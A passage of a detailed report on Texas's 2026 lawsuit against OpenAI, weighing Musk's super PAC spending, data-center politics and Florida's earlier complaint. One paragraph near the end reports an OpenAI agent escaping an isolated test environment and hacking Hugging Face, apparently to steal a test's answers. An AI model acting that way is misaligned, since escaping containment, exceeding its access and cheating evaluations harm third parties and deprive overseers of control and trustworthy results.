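Attorneys general of both parties pursued similar cases in 2026. Kentucky's Republican attorney general sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots exposed minors to sexual conduct and other harmful material. New Mexico's Democratic attorney general took Meta to trial, and in March a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for failing to protect children from exploitation. Crowell & Moring also describes suits against TikTok by a bipartisan group led by California and New York, and a joint case against Meta by California and more than 30 other states.

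These cases offer another explanation for when Paxton filed some of his suits. He sued Snap shortly after it settled claims on the eve of a major Los Angeles trial over social media addiction, as Bloomberg Government reported, so the subject was already in the news. A California jury also found social media companies liable in March, and after two such verdicts any attorney general might have filed more suits by May. A similar reason is harder to find for his suing TP-Link, Anzu Robotics, Lorex, Temu and Shein in one week.

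Paxton may have seen little difference between enforcing the law and campaigning. *How suing Biden more than 100 times fueled Ken Paxton's rise* (Klibanoff, 2026) presents his suits against the Biden administration as "sword and shield" in the Senate race. They gave him achievements to run on and something to set against his scandals. He had been building his career on litigation for years, and by 2026 technology companies had become popular targets.

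### AI and data centers in the race

Suing an AI company was good politics in Texas in 2026, partly because of a backlash against data centers, the large buildings full of computers that AI companies need. When Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor, began her campaign in 2025, nobody was raising data centers with candidates. Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Democrats try to harness data center backlash that's dividing rural Republicans*, that the issue was dividing rural Republicans by July 2026.

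Cobler summarized national polls that found opposition to data centers in both parties, a belief that social media companies have too much power, and widespread distrust of technology executives. Giorno (2026) reported in *Ken Paxton's Political Operation Rakes In Data Center Donations* that a June University of Texas poll indicated Texas voters were turning against data center construction.

Some of the anger concerned OpenAI itself. Rena Schroeder, a 62-year-old who cast her first presidential vote for Ronald Reagan, began to doubt her loyalty to the Republican Party when she learned of a huge data center that was part of OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project. *Texas Republicans have a data center problem* (The Gilmer Mirror, 2026), a reprint of a Texas Tribune article from May, opens with her story. In *Data centers are driving some conservative Texas voters away from the GOP*, Arauz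 Peña (2026) found "a handful" of conservatives in Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, who planned to vote for Democrats or stay at home. Interviews like these can't show how many votes the issue changed.

Still, Paxton needed rural voters. Klibanoff and Mahajan (2026) reported in *Data center backlash cracks rural Texas Republican wall* that rural Republican defections could decide how well Democrats did. The article appeared on the morning of 23 October, hours before news of the OpenAI suit. Four days later, Reason's *Will a data center backlash help James Talarico turn Texas blue?* (2026) described voters growing unhappy with the state's rapid growth and with the Republicans who had claimed credit for it.

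Data centers were an awkward subject for Paxton. Giorno found that the industry had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Paxton's political operation. In an interview released in May, Paxton called the issue "complicated". Hood County asked him in February whether it could temporarily block new data centers. Almost six months later he had not answered, though early that year he had issued two opinions that nobody had requested.

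Talarico took a clearer position on data centers, proposing on 22 July federal minimum standards for their effects on the power grid, the environment and jobs. He wanted to make large electricity users pay for their own grid connections and to require data centers to reuse their cooling water. He also called for repealing the state's sales-tax exemption for data centers, publishing the tax breaks that individual sites receive, and letting towns reject new projects (Guo, 2026, *Talarico calls for tighter regulation on data center development*). A US senator could not repeal the exemption, because it is state law. Talarico said he still welcomed the investment, but he blamed "billionaire-backed politicians" for the tax breaks.

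Talarico's proposals dealt with land, power, water and taxes, but not with what chatbots say to children. Suing over ChatGPT's safety let Paxton confront an unpopular AI company on that subject. He also didn't have to take a side on data centers, since the restrictions he sought on ChatGPT would not stop anyone from building one.

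## Musk's money in the Texas race, August to October 2026

Musk's money first reached the Texas Senate race in August 2026, about eleven weeks before the election. Paxton had already sued Snap, Netflix, Meta and Discord, so the money cannot explain those cases, but he had not yet sued OpenAI. Musk spent more than $200 million to help Paxton, most of it through the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC supporting Republican Senate candidates.

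### Paxton off the air

Paxton began the general election short of money. By early September he had raised $16.8 million and Talarico had raised $72 million (Hammann 2026, *Elon Musk's super PAC starts spending to boost Ken Paxton in Texas*).

Outside groups did not make up the difference. Lone Star Rising, the main super PAC supporting Talarico, raised almost $13 million from April to June, including $10 million from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Its pro-Paxton counterpart, Lone Star Liberty PAC, raised just under $4.3 million in that period from trial lawyers, oil and gas executives and others, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Lone Star Liberty PAC (2026) reported to the FEC that it had $34,998 in cash on 30 June, having spent the rest of the $9.2 million it had available that year.

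Talarico used his advantage to outspend Paxton's allies on television for much of the summer. He first ran positive advertisements that introduced him to voters. In late August he began attacking Paxton over the corruption allegations, The Texas Tribune reported. Paxton had no advertisements of his own on the air.

In a spring 2025 memo to donors, the Senate Leadership Fund estimated that electing Paxton could cost $150 million to $200 million, far more than electing Cornyn, according to *Inside Elon Musk's massive Texas rescue mission* by Isenstadt (2026), who covers Republican politics for Axios. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had backed Cornyn partly because he feared Paxton's scandals would help the Democrats. At the start of September, Senate Republican leaders still planned to put other states first and were leaving it to Trump to close the gap in Texas, according to The Gilmer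 Mirror's reprint of Hammann's article (2026). Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., had more than $400 million but had not committed any of it to Paxton.

### The $20 million agreement

In late August, Musk's chief political adviser, Chris Young, made the first approach by calling Alex Latcham, the president of the Senate Leadership Fund. Musk's team and the fund had both seen polls suggesting that Paxton's chances were falling. Young proposed that Musk give $5 million to a super PAC supporting Paxton if that PAC raised another $5 million.

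Latcham asked for more, suggesting that Musk give $10 million, the pro-Paxton group raise $5 million and the Senate Leadership Fund add $5 million. Young agreed, and within days Republicans had $20 million for television ads supporting Paxton. The coordination rules did not bar the call, because it did not involve Paxton's campaign.

Isenstadt does not name the group that received the money, but it was almost certainly Lone Star Liberty PAC. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) lists a $10 million gift to the PAC from Musk's trust. The detail that there were two payments of $5 million comes from Isenstadt. The PAC's spending is consistent with that account. It had almost no money at the start of July but had spent $18.9 million on the general election by early September, so it must have raised nearly all of that over the summer.

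Republican outside groups led by Lone Star Liberty PAC spent $11 million on advertising in one week in early September, according to the television station KEYT. Thune went on Fox News that week to call for Trump's money to be spent in Texas as well. On 5 September, Boak (2026) reported that Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., would put $10 million into the race.

Advertising in Texas is so expensive that $20 million would not last long. The Senate Leadership Fund and Musk's super PAC, America PAC, concluded that Paxton needed a much larger operation.

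### The gifts of 9 and 23 September

Republicans held a midterm convention in Dallas on 9 and 10 September. Thune told donors at a lunch there that the party had to hold Texas to keep its Senate majority, and Latcham argued for spending heavily on the race.

Musk gave the Senate Leadership Fund $75 million on 9 September, and the next day the fund transferred the same amount to Texas PAC, a new super PAC it had started to support Paxton. Musk gave another $83 million on 23 September, and the fund transferred that amount to Texas PAC the next day. These dates and amounts come from FEC filings, as ABC News reported in *How Elon Musk is bankrolling GOP’s hopes in Texas Senate race* (2026). On 15 October, the day the filings came out, Isenstadt had published the same figures for Musk's two gifts. Texas PAC's report also shows that it received $158 million.

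Isenstadt says the Senate Leadership Fund launched Texas PAC on 11 September, but ABC News reports that the PAC received $75 million on 10 September and describes it as a few weeks old. So 11 September was probably the date of the public announcement.

Musk gave $158 million of the $273 million that the Senate Leadership Fund raised from July to September, or nearly 58 percent. Its other donors together gave about $115 million.

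The filings do not prove that Musk paid for Texas PAC, though the matching sums suggest it. They do not establish that his particular dollars funded the transfers, according to Singh's *Elon Musk's $158M Donation Traced to GOP Group Backing Ken Paxton* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times report. They also do not show that he earmarked his gifts for Texas or arranged the transfers, according to EconoTimes' *Musk’s $446 Million Midterm Contributions Put Super PAC Power in Focus* (2026).

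The transfers depended heavily on Musk's money, though. The fund ended September with $155 million, so without his $158 million, the same payments would have left it about $3 million short. It could have funded Texas PAC only by spending everything it had or cutting spending elsewhere, and it had been unwilling for months to do that for Paxton. Young and Latcham had also been discussing Texas since August, so it is hard to believe that Musk did not know where the money was likely to go.

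The gifts became public before Paxton sued OpenAI on 23 October. Musk's representatives gave the totals to The New York Times, which published them on 12 October, and the filings followed three days later. On 17 October, Salon republished a Texas Tribune article by Birenbaum and Serrano (2026), *Elon Musk is the donor behind Senate Republicans’ massive rescue mission*. Musk also endorsed Paxton around the same time. Mesa places the endorsement in October, before Musk attacked Talarico on X as early voting began. By the time he sued, Paxton could have learned from public reports who was paying for much of his support.

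### How much of the money went to Texas

Musk gave more than $276 million to Republican groups from July to September. Raw Story's *Ken Paxton gets an Elon Musk-sized life raft* (2026) repeats the breakdown Musk's representatives gave The New York Times, and ABC News reported the same amounts after the filings came out.

| Recipient | Musk's gifts, July to September 2026 | Connection to the Texas Senate race |
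|---|---|---|
| Senate Leadership Fund | $158 million | The fund sent the same amount to Texas PAC |
| America PAC | $76 million | Texas was its largest single race |
| Congressional Leadership Fund | $20 million | None known; it supports House candidates |
| Lone Star Liberty PAC | $10 million | All for Paxton |
| Republican Governors Association | $10 million | None known |
| Republican Attorneys General Association | $2 million | None known |
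| **Total** | **$276 million** | |

Musk's trust gave $10 million directly to Lone Star Liberty PAC, a group that existed to support Paxton, which makes that money the easiest to trace. Another $158 million passed through the Senate Leadership Fund, bringing the total to $168 million, or about 61 percent of what Musk gave in those three months.

America PAC's spending has to be added separately, because the group worked in many states and was spending money Musk had given over two years. EconoTimes cites a Guardian analysis that found more than $33 million in spending for Paxton and $28 million against Talarico, or about $61 million if the two figures do not overlap. Nearly all of that came from Musk. America PAC had reported $215.97 million in contributions from individuals by 14 October, and Mesa puts Musk's gifts to it at $216 million.

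The three routes total about $229 million, which is consistent with Mesa's estimate of more than $200 million. The $229 million is the amount made available, and not all of it had been spent on advertising by mid-October. Singh reported that Texas PAC had spent more than $100 million of the $158 million it had received.

The remaining $32 million of Musk's gifts from July to September went to groups that work on races for the House, governor and attorney general, including $2 million to the Republican Attorneys General Association. Paxton was one of the country's best-known Republican attorneys general, but he was running for a different office, and nothing in the reports connects the $2 million to him. Musk also gave to groups that do not report to the FEC, so some of his spending may never be traceable to a race.

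No published breakdown lists a donation from Musk to Paxton's own campaign. One could easily be missing, because the published figures are in millions and the law limits such donations to a few thousand dollars, an amount that would have made no difference beside $158 million.

### America PAC's work in Texas

Musk founded America PAC in 2024 to help elect Trump. In November 2025 he reportedly authorized it to spend more than $100 million on the midterm elections, and he had given it more than $50 million before the summer gifts, according to ABC57's *Elon Musk’s super PAC starts spending to help GOP in midterms*.

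America PAC reported its first spending on 2026 candidates at the start of September. The spending totaled $800,475.74 across 44 items, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk’s America PAC enters the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). All of it was for printing, which usually means mailers, signs and flyers. Paxton's race received the largest share, about $247,000, compared with a little over $170,000 for Maine and $105,000 for Ohio. Most of the Texas spending was dated 20 August, so the PAC was already helping Paxton at about the time Young called Latcham, or shortly before.

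The group then built a canvassing operation in seven competitive Senate states and almost three dozen House districts. It focused on Trump supporters who did not vote regularly, and Texas Republicans came to depend on it to turn out their voters. Raw Story reports that some canvassers earned as little as $1.50 per door.

America PAC spent more than a third of its disclosed budget in Texas, more than on any other race. The share was about 36 percent by the Guardian's figures, which show $61 million spent in Texas out of a total of $171.69 million by 14 October.

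America PAC's message in Texas was mostly about religion, gender and immigration, and none of its reported material dealt with AI. Its main advertisement attacked Talarico for saying "God is nonbinary", and its door hangers accused him of a "radical trans agenda". The New York Times found that some of the group's literature overstated Democrats' positions. X users added corrections to the group's posts about Talarico's views on the border because it had used a debate clip that cut off mid-sentence.

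Porter (2026), in *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed*, reports that Musk made two more payments to America PAC, totaling $37.8 million, in the final weeks before the election, and gave it $3.1 million in goods or services just after. It is not clear whether the two payments came before or after Paxton sued OpenAI. America PAC refunded $20 million to Musk after the vote, so it evidently had more money than it could use.

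### What Musk gave over the whole election cycle

Published totals for Musk's giving differ by tens of millions of dollars. Mesa reports $445.6 million up to 14 October, including money from United States of America Inc., a nonprofit that Musk controls. After the December filings, Bloomberg put the final total at $486 million, according to Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026). Porter, citing CNBC, reports $515 million.

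The higher total probably includes gifts that the lower one leaves out, such as money for groups that do not report to the FEC. The late gifts do not explain the gap, because Bloomberg's and CNBC's totals both include the last $41 million. Adding that amount to Mesa's total gives almost exactly Bloomberg's figure, and adding it to the $474 million that Mesa cites from other tallies gives CNBC's. Neither total seems to subtract the $20 million refund.

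Most of Musk's money outside Texas also went to national Republican groups. Over the whole cycle, he gave $168 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, $10 million of it before September, and $30 million to the Congressional Leadership Fund. In January 2026 he gave $10 million to a super PAC supporting Nate Morris, who sought but did not win the Republican Senate nomination in Kentucky. He also gave $5 million to Texas Governor Greg Abbott, according to the campaign of Abbott's opponent.

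The roughly $229 million Musk gave for the Texas Senate race was about half of what he had given by mid-October. No other candidate seems to have received nearly as much help from him, but he was also paying for a national campaign.

### Talarico's fundraising

Talarico remained far ahead in money raised by the candidates themselves. From July to September he raised $64 million, a record for a Senate race, and Paxton raised $18 million. If Hammann's earlier totals ran to the end of June, Talarico had raised about $136 million by the end of September and Paxton about $35 million.

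Musk's $158 million was almost nine times what Paxton's campaign raised in the same three months, and more than Talarico had raised since entering the race. The comparison somewhat overstates Paxton's gain, because television stations must offer candidates their lowest rates in the 60 days before a general election but can charge super PACs more. Talarico's campaign could therefore buy more airtime per dollar than Texas PAC.

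Hoffman, who also came from the technology industry, spent $16.5 million to help Talarico, less than a tenth of what Musk spent. Mesa reports that total advertising in the race passed $500 million, with about $239 million of it from outside groups supporting Paxton.

Talarico made Musk's spending a campaign issue. On 19 October he said Musk wanted "his very own personal United States senator", and the next day he accused Musk of trying to buy the seat.

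### The reported reasons for the gifts

The main reason Republicans gave was control of the Senate. They were defending a four-seat majority and had close races in at least six other states. Andrew Romeo, a spokesman for America PAC, told The New York Times that a Democratic victory would risk making America "a socialist, woke and borderless country". Musk's own posts about Talarico were about immigration. He accused Talarico of wanting to open the borders and legalize immigrants to give Democrats a permanent majority.

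Musk's other gifts support this explanation. If he had wanted only to help Paxton, he would have had little reason to give $30 million to a fund for House candidates or to pay for canvassing in Maine and Ohio. Texas got the largest share, but it was also a very expensive state that Republicans had expected to win and were in danger of losing.

A related reason was to save money for other states. Isenstadt reports that Republicans feared having to take money from other close races to support Paxton. With Musk paying, the Senate Leadership Fund could advertise heavily in Texas and still defend seats in Kansas and South Carolina, where the races had become unexpectedly close. The $158 million was near the bottom of the range that the fund's 2025 memo had predicted a Paxton candidacy would cost, more than a year before he sued OpenAI, so the size of the gifts does not need a special explanation.

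Musk's reconciliation with Trump helps explain why he was giving to Republicans, though not why he put so much into Texas. He fell out with Trump in 2025, considered starting a third party and said he would do "a lot less" political spending. Thune visited him at Tesla's factory in Austin that year to discuss the elections, but Musk made no commitments then. In December he gave $10 million, split evenly between the main Republican funds for the House and the Senate, according to Legal Insurrection's *Elon Musk Pours Millions Into GOP 2026 Midterm Fight* (2026).

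Musk also had interests that a friendly Senate or state government could help. He was pressing the Senate to pass the SAVE Act, a Trump-backed bill that would require proof of citizenship to register to vote. Tesla, SpaceX and X have their headquarters in Texas, and Tesla began building a semiconductor factory in Grimes County in August. Talarico accused Musk of trying to buy a state park in South Texas, but offered no evidence of a deal to trade political support for public land. Abbott said no vote on a sale was imminent.

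Raw Story comes closest to connecting the gifts with Paxton's work as attorney general. It notes that Paxton had investigated opponents of Musk such as Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media. Musk therefore had reason to see Paxton as a useful official before helping him.

No report on the gifts mentions Musk, Young or anyone at the Senate Leadership Fund discussing OpenAI or AI policy. Isenstadt's account of the negotiations, the fullest of these, covers only polls, advertising costs and the Senate majority. This is weak evidence against a connection with the lawsuit. The gifts made sense without one, but anyone who had asked for a favor would be very unlikely to tell a reporter, and Isenstadt, who published his account eight days before Paxton sued, had no particular reason to ask about OpenAI.

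## The suit of 23 October 2026 and the earlier Florida suit

When Paxton sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October 2026, at least nine other states had already sued the company. Florida sued first, on 1 June, almost three months before Musk's adviser offered money for advertising in the Texas Senate race. Paxton's office copied passages of its petition almost word for word from Florida's complaint. The copied passages cannot have originated with Musk's gifts in September, so the passages Texas added are more useful for judging its motives.

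### What Texas alleges

The petition has two counts, one under the DTPA and one under the SCOPE Act. The DTPA count concerns how ChatGPT's behavior differs from what OpenAI told the public. According to Bot Mutiny, Texas alleges that OpenAI presented the chatbot as reliable and safe although it makes errors and "promotes self-harm to users", and failed to warn people of the dangers. Texas also alleges that ChatGPT falsely presents itself as having human emotions, which wins users' trust and keeps them talking.

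Texas supports this with three incidents. A Texas teenager, Sam Nelson, died in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly told him he could safely combine kratom, a herbal drug, with Xanax. Phoenix Ikner, a student at Florida State University, asked ChatGPT questions before a campus shooting in 2025 that killed two people and injured six. Texas also states that Jesse Van Rootselaar killed nine people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, after long conversations with ChatGPT. Texas relies on news reports and lawsuits by the families of the dead for some of this. The DTPA largely excludes claims for injury and death, so the incidents help Texas only if they show that OpenAI's assurances of safety were false.

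The petition opens with Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, an essay by a Hawaii resident who sued the company himself, dates the remark to June and concedes that Altman was "probably joking". The remark is poor evidence of deception because Altman made it six months before he helped found OpenAI, and it was a warning about AI, not an assurance.

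In the SCOPE Act count, Texas alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check and that the paid version asks for an age without verifying it. It also alleges that OpenAI does not ask who a child's parents are and does not give verified parents the tools the act requires, such as a way to limit the sale of a child's personal information. Texas cites a report by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, which found that one in three teenagers use AI chatbots for social interaction and relationships. The finding supports the claim that minors are at risk, but it does not settle whether the act covers ChatGPT.

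The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in May that judges had blocked parts of the act as unconstitutionally vague and that Paxton was suing under what remained. In late August, the state asked a federal appeals court to reconsider a challenge to the act (MLex, *Texas asks US appeals court to revisit challenge to SCOPE Act*, 2026). Social media companies invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. Texas replied that the law should not protect companies from responsibility for "their own expressive choices". That argument could work better against OpenAI than against a social network, because OpenAI's own software writes ChatGPT's answers.

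### What Texas wants the court to order

Texas seeks up to $10,000 per DTPA violation, disgorgement (an order to give up unlawful gains) and its legal fees. It states the amount as "over $1,000,000", one of the standard categories in Texas court rules rather than an estimate of what the case is worth. It has also requested a jury.

The proposed injunction would affect OpenAI's business more than a fine would. It would bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Texas, and from releasing a new model to Texans until a court-approved independent evaluator had reviewed the model's safety guardrails and agreed to the release. Texas also wants an order to stop the chatbot from giving users tips on suicide, eating disorders and violence (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). Texas asks for a temporary injunction as well as a permanent one, so a judge could impose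 some of these terms long before a trial.

Both main terms go beyond the laws behind them. The SCOPE Act regulates how a service treats minors and lets parents supervise them, but it does not ban minors from the services it covers. Neither the SCOPE Act nor the DTPA provides for the approval of new products. A judge who required such approval would have to choose an evaluator and decide how safe a model must be, without a statutory standard.

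Plaintiffs often ask for more than they expect to get, and an extreme demand can be useful in settlement talks. Still, the hold on new models would help OpenAI's competitors more than any other demand in the suit, and a claim about misleading advertising does not obviously call for it, because a court could forbid the false assurances of safety.

Texas also wants to hold Altman personally liable, which Smalley calls "an unusual move". A chief executive does not ordinarily pay for his company's violations personally, but a court can hold him liable for deception he took part in or directed. Florida had already sued Altman personally in June, so this part of the Texas petition need not be a favor to Musk, who has a long personal quarrel with Altman.

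### Florida's complaint of 1 June

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation of OpenAI on 9 April 2026. He said the company had hurt children and "facilitated the recent FSU mass shooting" (Fabbro, 2026, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). State prosecutors also opened a criminal investigation after reading Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General. Florida therefore had a local reason to pursue OpenAI, and began pursuing it before Musk's trial against the company opened at the end of April.

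Uthmeier sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June in Highlands County, in rural central Florida. Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026) called it the first suit by a state against Altman and his company. The 83-page filing opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's page on parental controls, according to Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026), and its first numbered paragraph reads only "Not so."

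The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes OpenAI advertisements in which ChatGPT helps to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and Altman's promotion of the GPT-5 model as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida contrasts these claims with an international study of AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, which found errors in about 45 percent of their answers about world events. A deception case needs specific public statements like OpenAI's. But an advertisement that shows a farmer using ChatGPT does not promise that it is always right, and the study also covered other companies' chatbots.

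Florida alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state also alleges that he overruled safety staff to launch GPT-4o before a Google release.

Florida's suit has ten counts, while Texas's has two. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, lists negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance alongside the state's consumer-protection law, and ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* adds gross negligence. Under strict liability, a maker can owe damages for a defective product even if it was careful. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the rights of the public, and a court can order whoever caused it to remedy it. These claims let Florida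 argue about physical harm directly, while Texas has to use the same harm to prove that OpenAI lied.

| | Florida, 1 June 2026 | Texas, 23 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Circuit court, Highlands County | District court, Collin County |
| Defendants | Five OpenAI companies and Altman | Several OpenAI companies and Altman |
| Counts | Ten, under consumer-protection law and common law | Two, under the DTPA and the SCOPE Act |
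| Penalty | Up to $10,000 per violation | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Other money | Damages and disgorgement | Disgorgement and legal fees |
| Injunction | An end to the deceptive practices and the nuisance | No ChatGPT for minors; outside approval of new models; no tips on self-harm or violence |
| Rise in OpenAI's value | $17 billion to over $850 billion | $17 billion to over $1.4 trillion |

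Texas may have copied its request for outside approval of new models from Florida's suit, but it is unclear whether Florida made the same request. If it did not, someone working for Texas added the restriction most useful to Musk's company, and it would be worth knowing who proposed it.

### The shared passages

Two paragraphs of Florida's introduction, about 125 words, reappear in Texas's petition or press release with small changes. Both states claim that "the rise of OpenAI is attributable to a web of deceit". Both then refer to the exploitation of users, "(including Floridians)" in Florida's version and "(including Texans)" in Texas's. Texas also repeats Florida's complaint about OpenAI's "careless introduction of ChatGPT to Florida and the world", with its own name in place of Florida's.

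Both then list the same harms in the same order, from mass shooters through suicides to addicted minors. According to Florida's complaint and Texas's petition, ChatGPT "feigns human compassion" to collect children's data. Paxton's press release, which Klibanoff quotes, uses "fakes" instead of "feigns". The release also repeats Florida's sentence about OpenAI's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race", changing "danger" to "dangers" at the end.

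Attorneys general often reuse each other's work, and there is nothing improper about it. The copying makes the petition's harsh language about OpenAI weaker evidence of Musk's influence, because Uthmeier's office had published that language by June. But it also means that Texas did not need a long investigation. With Florida's complaint as a model, a few lawyers could have written much of the petition in weeks, and they could have done so as easily after Musk's gifts as before them.

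### Evidence from Musk's trial

Florida's complaint draws on Musk's case against OpenAI. Florida quotes Brockman's private notes about abandoning the nonprofit, including the remark that "making the money for us sounds great and all", to show that OpenAI's leaders were thinking about profit as early as 2017. Its sources for the notes are two press reports about Musk's trial. Musk lost that trial two weeks before Florida sued, but it had put material about OpenAI's leaders into the public record, so any state could use it without speaking to him.

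News accounts of the Texas petition do not mention any reference to Musk, xAI or the trial. The petition could still include Florida's passage about the notes, because Texas borrowed other passages from Florida. Even then, the notes would not be a sign of contact with Musk, since newspapers had printed them in May.

It is also unclear whether Musk supported Uthmeier. The published breakdown of Musk's gifts from July to September 2026 lists none to Uthmeier. It does list $2 million to the Republican Attorneys General Association, which helps elect Republican attorneys general, and Florida was electing its attorney general that November. But Musk gave that money after Florida had sued. The breakdown does not cover earlier gifts or gifts that would appear only in Florida's state records.

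### When Texas began looking at OpenAI

If Paxton's office began investigating OpenAI before Musk's money arrived, the link between the investigation and the money would be weaker. The office had been interested in chatbots for almost two years. In December 2024, when it opened its investigation of Character.AI and 14 other companies, it said the protections of the state's privacy laws extend to "how minors interact with AI products". In August 2025 it demanded documents from Meta and Character.AI over chatbots that might lead children to believe they were getting real therapy. The law firm Hudson Cook, describing the demands for its clients, noted that other SCOPE Act investigations of AI developers were continuing.

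The legal theory behind the October suit is older than Musk's gifts, but the choice of OpenAI seems to be newer. No Texas investigation of ChatGPT's safety for children before October 2026 is publicly known, although Paxton often announces investigations when he opens them. ChatGPT was already the most popular chatbot when he opened the 2024 and 2025 inquiries.

Texas may have joined a larger inquiry in June 2026, when several states subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT's users (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026) puts the number of attorneys general at 42 and reports that New York served the subpoena, which demanded records on advertising, user data, minors and internal policies. It is not clear whether Paxton was one of the 42. A coalition that large may well have included Texas, but Paxton frequently brings his own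 cases instead of joining those led by Democratic states. If he did join, his office was investigating OpenAI over children almost three months before Musk's first gift to the Senate Leadership Fund.

The earliest firm evidence of Paxton's interest in OpenAI is a letter that he and 14 other Republican attorneys general wrote to Altman on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). In July, during a test of hacking ability, an OpenAI agent had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, apparently to steal the answers to the test. According to the letter, OpenAI learned that its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

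The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve documents in 11 categories and to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could do so safely. They warned that the company might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws, and they mentioned court sanctions for destroying evidence "if litigation were to ensue". Alabama then issued a subpoena on 24 August as part of an investigation into the hacking (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Texas is not known to have taken a similar step.

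The letter came 37 days before Musk's first gift to the Senate Leadership Fund and about two weeks before America PAC's first known spending for Paxton. Paxton was therefore willing to threaten OpenAI before Musk's money reached his race. But the letter is only modest evidence of an independent investigation, because Paxton was one of 15 signatories, the letterhead was Iowa's, and the subject was hacking, which is not among the main accusations in the October suit.

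The July incident might also explain why Texas asked for outside approval of new models, since one of the models involved was unreleased. But requiring an evaluator to approve a model before its release in Texas would not have prevented the agent's escape, because it happened during internal testing.

### The weeks before the suit

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All but Arizona and West Virginia had signed the August letter, which suggests that the signatories had continued to pursue OpenAI. Bot Mutiny also cites an Axios report that on the same day the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic. British Columbia had also sued OpenAI and Altman over the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

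| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before the Texas suit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April | Florida announces its investigation | 197 |
| 18 May | Jury finds that Musk sued OpenAI too late | 158 |
| 1 June | Florida sues | 144 |
| 3 August | Paxton signs the letter to Altman | 81 |
| 9 September | Musk gives the Senate Leadership Fund $75 million | 44 |
| 23 September | Musk gives it another $83 million | 30 |
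| 12 October | The New York Times reports the totals of Musk's gifts | 11 |
| 14 October | Eight more states sue OpenAI | 9 |
| 15 October | Official filings confirm Musk's gifts | 8 |
| 19 October | Early voting opens in Texas | 4 |
| 23 October | Texas sues | 0 |
| 3 November | Election day | 11 after |

Paxton sued exactly thirty days after Musk's second gift, but that timing proves little. The eight states' suits are closer in time and concern the same subject. If they prompted Paxton's decision, his office had to move fast, because the DTPA's seven-day notice rule would normally have left it only two days to contact OpenAI. It could have done so if it borrowed the text of its suit or knew in advance what the other states were planning.

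An attorney general could also have had political reasons to sue OpenAI in October that did not involve Musk, because six of the eight states that sued were electing an attorney general on 3 November. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and Musk's $2 million gift to their association could have encouraged them. The gift is unlikely to explain why Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, a Democrat, sued on the same day.

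Paxton could expect publicity from the suit before the election but almost no legal progress. Under Texas court rules, a defendant's answer is due on the first Monday more than 20 days after it receives the petition. Even if Texas had delivered the petition on the day it sued, OpenAI's answer would not have been due until 16 November. Only an emergency request could have brought the case before a judge sooner. The state would have lost little by waiting until after the vote, unless it thought children were in immediate danger, in which case it is hard to see why it had not sued in the summer.

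### Ashley Keller and Tony Buzbee

The state's outside counsel in the case include Ashley Keller and Tony Buzbee. Private lawyers represent Texas in much of Paxton's high-profile technology litigation, and Klibanoff calls Keller a "frequent flyer". Keller's firm, Keller Postman, also represented the state in the facial-recognition case that Meta settled. Buzbee defended Paxton at his impeachment trial.

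It is unclear what Texas agreed to pay its outside lawyers for the OpenAI case. State law allows a contingent fee, which they collect only if the state recovers money. The base fee is the hours they record multiplied by a reasonable hourly rate, and the state can normally multiply that amount by up to four because the lawyers risk earning nothing.

Critics of such contracts say that lawyers who use the state's power should not profit from how they use it. A contingent fee gives them a reason to go after the richest company instead of the worst offender, and to settle for money instead of changes to a product. An attorney general can also use the contracts to reward his friends, and Buzbee's appointment raises that suspicion, whatever his abilities. Defenders usually answer that taxpayers pay no fee if the case fails and that a state needs specialist help against a company that can outspend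 it, and Texas can cite the Meta settlement as a strong example.

If Keller and Buzbee are working for a contingent fee, they had a financial reason to want a case against a company worth over $1.4 trillion, regardless of who was paying for Paxton's advertising. Keller's regular work for the state could also explain why the OpenAI suit resembles Paxton's other technology cases. The fee is a weaker explanation for the hold on new models, which would not bring in money for the lawyers to share, though the threat of it might push OpenAI towards a larger settlement.

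## How the parties and the press described the motive

None of the outlets known to have covered the suit before the election wrote that Paxton had filed it to help Musk. The Texas Tribune came closest, mentioning Musk's rivalry with Altman and his support for Paxton in the same sentence. Other outlets mentioned the campaign but not Musk, or neither. The known coverage appeared between 23 and 26 October, when Texans were already voting.

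### The Texas Tribune's two versions

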